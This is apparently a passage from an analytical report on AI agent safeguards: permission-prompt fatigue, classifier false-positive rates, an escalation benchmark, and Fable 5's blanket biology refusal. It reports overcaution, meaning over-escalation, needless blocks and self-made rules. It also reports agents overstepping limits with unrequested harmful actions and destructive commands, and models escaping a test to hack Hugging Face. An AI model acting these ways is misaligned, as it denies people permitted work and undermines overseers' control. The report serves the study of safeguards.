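Permission prompts don't protect anyone if users approve everything. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command among dozens. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

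Anthropic tested how closely 1,053 paid testers paid attention to permission prompts. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

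People caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. It would also have meant prompting a person to approve every action.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

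The classifier does less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. On 52 real overeager actions, an earlier version missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

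These results suggest asking people fewer, broader questions. A user could approve a plan that states which files, accounts and systems the agent may change, and an automatic check could then compare each action with that plan. People seem to give such questions more attention, and the plan would give the checker the scope it lacked in Yang's tests. A person would still have to approve the riskiest actions. Errico also warns that attackers can forge approval prompts, so that a person approves one action while the system runs another.

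### DiscernBench: when agents decide whether to escalate

An agent can also decide for itself when to involve a person. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether models correctly choose to cooperate with a request, refuse it, or escalate it to a higher authority. Its 600 scenarios are condensed from public records, mainly of transport accidents and emergencies, and in each one a supervisor or colleague makes a request. Each request is worded in four ways: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and backed by the claim that others agree. Cooperating, refusing, and escalating are each the correct response in a third of the resulting 2,400 cases.

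The study compared three set-ups. In the first, one agent decided alone. In the second, a specialist considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight together, then advised a second agent, which decided. In the third, three specialists each considered one of these issues and could revise their views if they disagreed. A final agent then decided. Over-escalation is the share of cases calling for cooperation or refusal that the model escalated.

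| Model | One agent: accuracy | One agent: over-escalation | Three specialists: accuracy | Three specialists: over-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 5% | 67% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 7% | 55% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 7% | 60% | 42% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 63% | 4% | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | Under 1% | 50% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
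| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Average | 59% | 4% | 55% | 28% |

With a single specialist, average accuracy was 60 per cent and over-escalation was 16 per cent, so splitting the same questions among three specialists produced more escalation and no better decisions. One reason is how the final agent handled disagreement. When one specialist recommended escalation against the other two, Mistral followed that specialist 70 per cent of the time, but it followed a lone recommendation to cooperate in only 0.2 per cent of cases. For most of the models, a majority vote among the specialists would have led to less escalation.

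A model can rarely over-escalate and still make poor decisions. Llama 3.2 3B never escalated a case unnecessarily, but it was right in fewer than half of the cases it decided alone, probably because it hardly ever escalated anything.

All eight models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The labels also reflect a single standard for escalation, while real institutions' standards differ. The agents couldn't ask a question before deciding, as a sensible employee often would. The design's effect is still worth testing in newer systems, because needless escalation adds to approval fatigue. If an agent receives 1,000 requests that it should settle itself, an over-escalation rate of 4 per cent sends 40 of them to a person, and a rate of 28 per cent sends 280.

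### How false positives accumulate

Even a very accurate check will eventually block something harmless if an agent runs it often enough. If each check wrongly blocks a harmless action with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in *n* checks is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a rate of 0.1 per cent and 500 checks, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

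| False-positive rate per check | 50 checks | 500 checks | 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses the rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls. Auto mode's classifier is a two-stage cascade. The fast first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of those calls. The slower second stage removed most of those mistakes, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

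Anthropic tries to limit the disruption from each wrong block. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and instructs it to find a safer way without trying to get round the block, so a mistake usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports one company's own count, in which about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so wrong blocks affected a smaller share of sessions.

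In practice, checks aren't independent, mainly because flagged text stays in the conversation and can trigger the next check too. Anthropic tells API developers to remove or reword the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. In one incident with Codex, a user reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue", and the log recorded 15 identical terminations. The last eight came within seconds, before the agent had used any tool.

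If 0.1 per cent of checks wrongly block an action, a task with 500 checks will have an average of half a wrong block. If these errors were independent, about 39 per cent of tasks would have at least one. If they always came in runs of ten, only about 5 per cent of tasks would be affected, but each of those would probably fail. Independent errors would reach Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row in only about one in two million tasks of this length, while runs of ten would reach it in every affected task.

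### What a blocked task leaves behind

An agent blocked partway through a task may already have changed something, unlike a model that refuses to answer a question. Suppose the pharmacy's agent is moving the standing order for insulin to a new wholesaler. It cancels the old order, and then a classifier wrongly blocks the new one. Now no insulin is on its way, though either completing the task or refusing it at the start would have been safe. If the agent had placed the new order first, a wrongful block would at worst have left the old order in place.

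The Codex incident is one of 30 that Yan (2026) reconstructed in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* from public reports about coding agents. Yan chose well-documented cases, so the counts don't show how common such problems are. No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 cases the person noticed only after the damage. Intervention fully contained the problem in six cases.

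Stopping an agent or retrying its action sometimes made things worse. One user of Google's Gemini CLI typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without first checking for any. In another case, one part of Codex reported an error after another part had already made the change, so the retry created duplicate work.

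Huang and Zhou describe a design in which every step has another that reverses it. That helps with orders and files, but not with an email already sent. The reversing step is also an action, so a classifier may block it.

Developers who use fallback have a similar problem. When a weaker Claude model takes over partway through an answer, it gets the text but not the first model's calls to the application's own tools, and Anthropic tells developers to drop those calls from the conversation history. If the application had already run a call that placed an order, the new model would have no record of it. An application can avoid this by waiting for the complete response before it runs any calls. Tools that run on Anthropic's servers are easier to handle because, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a retry that continues a partial answer doesn't run completed server tools again.

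In three of Yan's cases, the system blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised and gave them no way to proceed. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and set approval to "never", yet it still couldn't delete files they had selected. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", and because approval was off, they couldn't approve the deletion. A hidden setting for each task had overridden the visible one.

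Yan proposes that a block should come with a consistent reason and a way to approve exactly that action. After a stop, the interface should separate completed actions from cancelled ones and, before the user resumes, show which steps the agent will repeat. Yan hasn't yet tested these proposals. One of the users had already needed to know which steps would be repeated when Codex, after two restarts, offered an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user didn't click it because the agent might have repeated work that had already taken effect.

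## When is blanket refusal better than graduated restriction?

Blanket refusal is quick to set up and hard to get around because the developer doesn't have to judge each request within a subject, but it also turns away many people the developer would gladly help. The fullest public test of this trade-off is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic relaxed the block in August and explained both decisions. A less capable Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 wouldn't, so the effect on users was fairly mild.

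### The case for refusing a whole subject

Blanket refusal makes most sense when attackers can disguise their purpose. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Someone working on a weapon could therefore describe each step truthfully and still sound like a drug researcher. Such a request contains little evidence that a classifier could use to separate good purposes from bad ones, while a classifier that blocks all biology only has to recognise the subject. Attackers can also disguise the subject, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, but this tends to make the answers worse.

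A rule without exceptions also gives users no reason to invent credentials. A model that judges each request individually may accept false credentials, and newer models aren't always harder to fool. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

The potential harm in biology is also unusually large and uncertain. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, could help with known chemical or biological weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for help with new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill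 could help someone design a dangerous virus, which nobody could recall once it had spread.

In June, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests to Fable 5 because this let it release the model sooner. Its earlier models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain that these were enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research outside that set. Releasing Fable 5 with only the narrow classifiers would have meant accepting a risk Anthropic couldn't estimate well, and waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the whole model. The broad block let people outside biology use the model while Anthropic built better classifiers.

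Supporters also say that a blanket rule is predictable. A biologist who knows that Fable 5 doesn't do biology can plan around it, but she has to guess how a rule that depends on fine detail will apply to her. In practice, a blanket rule is less predictable than it sounds, because it can be as hard to tell whether a request falls within a subject as whether its purpose is harmful. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable 5 on launch day to help rewrite salmon, his widely used program for analysing RNA data, in the programming language Rust. Fable 5 flagged the request at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro could hardly have predicted this, since he was asking for programming help and Opus models had already helped him move other programs to Rust fairly smoothly. The biology classifier probably reacted to the program's subject.

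### The case for graduated restriction

Nearly everyone a blanket rule stops is harmless. If one biology request in 10,000 came from someone dangerous, refusing the subject would turn away 9,999 honest requests to stop that one. The news site Silicon Canals reports that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the classifier fired on practically the first message of new programming sessions.

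Withholding a stronger model's help most hurts the people who would benefit from it most. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. A drug company using Fable 5 for the same work got help from Opus 4.8 instead. Clinicians also got less help before August, when Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would give health professionals more support with clinical tasks.

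Graduated restriction can also be safer than refusal within the same conversation. OpenAI found that GPT-5, which it trained to give partial answers, was more helpful than o3 and made fewer serious mistakes. Suppose a doctor asks how a snake's venom lowers blood pressure and how to treat a patient. A model can explain both without explaining how to isolate the toxin. Refusing would delay the doctor only to protect a method she didn't ask for.

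Partial answers protect less against a weapons programme that needs many small pieces of ordinary science, since the pieces can add up. They work better for some biology requests than for others, so a single rule for the whole subject was bound to be wrong in some cases.

### How many sessions did Fable 5's safeguards affect?

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. Silicon Canals misquotes the announcement as saying that the safeguards triggered "in more than 95% of sessions", apparently by merging two of its sentences.

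That figure came from early data and covers every subject with a fallback, including cybersecurity and distillation, so the share for biology alone was smaller. But the average doesn't show how often biologists were interrupted. Suppose that 30 sessions in 1,000 concern biology and the classifiers interrupt 29 of them, along with 15 of the other 970. The overall rate is 4.4 per cent, but biologists lose Fable 5 in 97 per cent of their sessions, compared with 1.5 per cent for everyone else.

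The low average still supports Anthropic's decision to launch. A delay would have affected everyone, while the broad block affected a small minority of sessions and gave those users a weaker model instead of nothing. But the average doesn't measure how disruptive each block was. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, which is more disruptive than a switch at the start.

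### What the August retuning changed

After the retuning, Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so the block had narrowed from the whole subject to its professional, dual-use part. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version keeps this arrangement, but affected teams can now apply for verified access.

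If the launch version blocked almost every biology request and the mix of requests stayed the same, an 85 per cent cut in fallbacks means the new version still blocks roughly 15 per cent of them. It blocks some of these by mistake and others because they are dual-use requests that the classifier is meant to catch under the policy. Anthropic hasn't given the proportions.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the most important figure, the share of harmful requests that each version missed, and readers can't work it out from the drop in fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier flagged 9,500 of 10,000 biology requests, including all ten harmful ones. If the new classifier flags 1,425, fallbacks fall by 85 per cent whether it catches all ten harmful requests or only six.

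A short calculation shows how much depends on this number. Let *r* be the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the share of honest requests that the new classifier blocks, and *m* the share of harmful requests it misses. *B* is the benefit of letting Fable 5 answer an honest request and *H* the harm of letting it answer a harmful one, both compared with an answer from the fallback model. The new classifier is better than blocking everything if the benefit it restores exceeds the harm it lets through:

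(1 − r)(1 − f)B > rmH

This gives the highest miss rate the developer should accept:

m < (1 − r)(1 − f)B / (rH)

The table uses invented values, with one request in 10,000 harmful and 15 per cent of honest requests still blocked.

| Harm of one missed request, compared with the benefit of one honest answer | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 85% |
| 100,000 times | 8.5% |
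| 1 million times | 0.85% |
| 10 million times | 0.085% |

Even a very poor classifier is better than refusing everyone when the potential harm is at the lowest level, but at the highest level, catching 99.9 per cent of harmful requests isn't good enough. The classifier's miss rate has to come from tests with determined attackers, who will try many wordings and keep the one that works.

Anthropic's change was probably an improvement, because answering a question about mitochondria or a cholesterol result would help a weapon-maker very little. But without the miss rate, nobody outside the company can check whether the change also let more dangerous requests through.

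### The July redeployment

The US government caused the longest interruption to Fable 5. On June 12, three days after the launch, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it applied the restriction as a blanket refusal and suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until July 1.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) illustrates what defenders stood to lose with the example of Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the restrictions were slowing the people who repair software. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity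 professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the government had wanted a complete shutdown all along.

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the classifier that targets the Amazon researchers' bypass, which also flags more harmless coding. The classifier prevented almost no uplift, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. US government researchers also tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

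The trade let Anthropic bring the model back. It may have been worthwhile, since a programmer whose debugging questions occasionally go to Opus 4.8 is better off than one who has no access to Fable 5 at all. But after any publicised bypass, a developer has a strong reason to block more, even when the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Ordinary users lose out, but each loses too little to attract much attention.

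Better evidence supports the wide safety margin on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The bounty result is more informative because attackers can keep trying after a single request fails.

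### Complaints about over-blocking

Security staff complain that safeguards stop them from studying attacks. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked them because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

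Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, uses the incident to argue that safeguards take time from defenders when they can least spare it. Bianco, who writes for Talos, Cisco's security research group, also cites a model that refuses to decode disguised malware. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. Hugging Face gives similar advice about preparation, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

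Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, Anthropic's policy wasn't at fault, because it classes log analysis and incident response as benign. The classifiers presumably reacted to the attack code in the log. A better classifier would therefore have helped Hugging Face where a more permissive policy wouldn't, and a verified account that loosened the safeguards might have helped too.

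Anthropic generally responds to such complaints by saying it set the safeguards cautiously on purpose, knew this would frustrate people, and will narrow them as it learns. Since October it has also offered verified access for incident response, though not on the Fable models.

Verifying users helps only if the classifier then treats them differently. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises over 30 reports that Claude Code users filed in April 2026. Some users said Opus 4.7 had flagged teaching material for cybersecurity labs. Others said that when they used the API, the system ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved. So few reports from so many users can't establish an error rate, but ignoring an approved exemption is a fault however rarely it happens. That is true even though Anthropic now warns approved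 members to expect some blocks.

The most recent complaints concern AI research, and their causes are harder to determine. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November several users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their work. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is running. However, it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, so the model is only about as good at them as Opus 5.5. He attributed some of the other reports to "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task.

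Limiting a skill in training is the most complete form of blanket refusal. Users can't restore the skill by rewording a request or using a stolen account, but verified researchers can't get access to it either unless the developer trains a separate model. As with the hidden restriction in June, the user sees no notice.

### Do restrictions matter when attackers can use open-weight models?

Bianco argues that attackers don't need to break Claude's safeguards because they can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions, or strip the safety training out of another model. If so, refusals slow down only the people who obey the rules. He also writes that after companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they run themselves.

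The usual reply to the objection that attackers can switch to open models is that a restriction has to be judged by uplift, meaning how much the restricted model would improve an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker would succeed at a task 40 per cent of the time with the best open model and 60 per cent with Fable 5. Refusing the request lowers the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If open models improve until they succeed 58 per cent of the time, the same refusal lowers it by only two points. The objection therefore holds only for tasks where open models have caught up.

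Bianco's argument that attackers have alternatives also applies to defenders. If an open model is nearly as good as Fable 5, an honest user whom Fable 5 refuses can switch to it and lose little capability, but switching takes time. An attacker can choose and set up his model months ahead, while a defender may discover during an incident that hers won't help. Hugging Face coped because it could run a large model on its own machines, but many organisations can't. Bianco's complaint about lost time is therefore stronger than his argument about alternatives.

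How far open models lag depends on the task, and the public evidence is patchy. GLM-5.2 could analyse a large attack log, and Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, so the gap had evidently closed for that kind of work by mid-2026. On difficult exploits, Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's June tests, but both are Claude models, so the results don't show how far behind open models were. Bianco believes open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning but gives no measurement. Evidence is thinnest for advanced biology, where the size of the gap matters most.

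The Hugging Face break-in complicates the substitution argument. Safeguards hindered a defender, but the incident also shows how much damage a leading model can do without them. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test. Bianco says OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails for that test. The models did in hours what would take a skilled person weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

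While only a restricted model can find a certain kind of software flaw, its approved users can repair the software before everyone else gets the same ability. Even a short head start can be valuable, but only if the developer gives defenders access, so in cybersecurity the argument from uplift favours verified access over blanket refusal. The argument is weaker in biology, because Mozilla can release a repaired browser within weeks but vaccines take much longer to develop and produce. A head start of a few months is therefore less useful in biology, and a leak is more harmful.

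### Conditions that favour each approach

| Condition | Blanket refusal is better when | Graduated restriction is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A single missed request could cause mass harm | Most missed requests would do limited damage |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the harm | Someone can repair, refund or restore what was lost |
| Classifier accuracy | Disguised requests look just like honest ones | The classifier catches nearly all harmful requests and few honest ones |
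| Verifiable identity | The developer can't check who is asking | It can check users and watch their accounts afterwards |
| Substitutes | Attackers can't get equal help elsewhere, but honest users have a tolerable alternative | Anyone can get the same help elsewhere |

Severity and reversibility deserve the most weight, because they determine how good a classifier has to be before a developer can rely on it, but they aren't enough to decide the question. Biology includes some of the most dangerous knowledge, yet refusing to explain mitochondria prevents no harm, because the explanation is in any textbook. A developer with good reason to use blanket refusal should therefore apply it to the smallest subject its classifier can recognise reliably. In June, Anthropic judged that this subject was nearly all of biology. By August, it had a classifier that could identify the professional, dual-use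 part.

Classifiers, identity checks and open models can change within months, so a blanket refusal that was justified at launch can soon become unjustified. A developer could guard against this by setting a review date and publishing the miss rate alongside the number of blocked requests.

The invented pharmacy's ban on changing prescriptions is a blanket refusal that meets most of these conditions. Nobody can take back a tablet once the patient has swallowed it, and honest staff can still telephone the doctor. A ban on all questions about medicines would be much harder to defend. It would stop a customer from asking whether to take her tablets with food, even though the leaflet in the box gives the answer.
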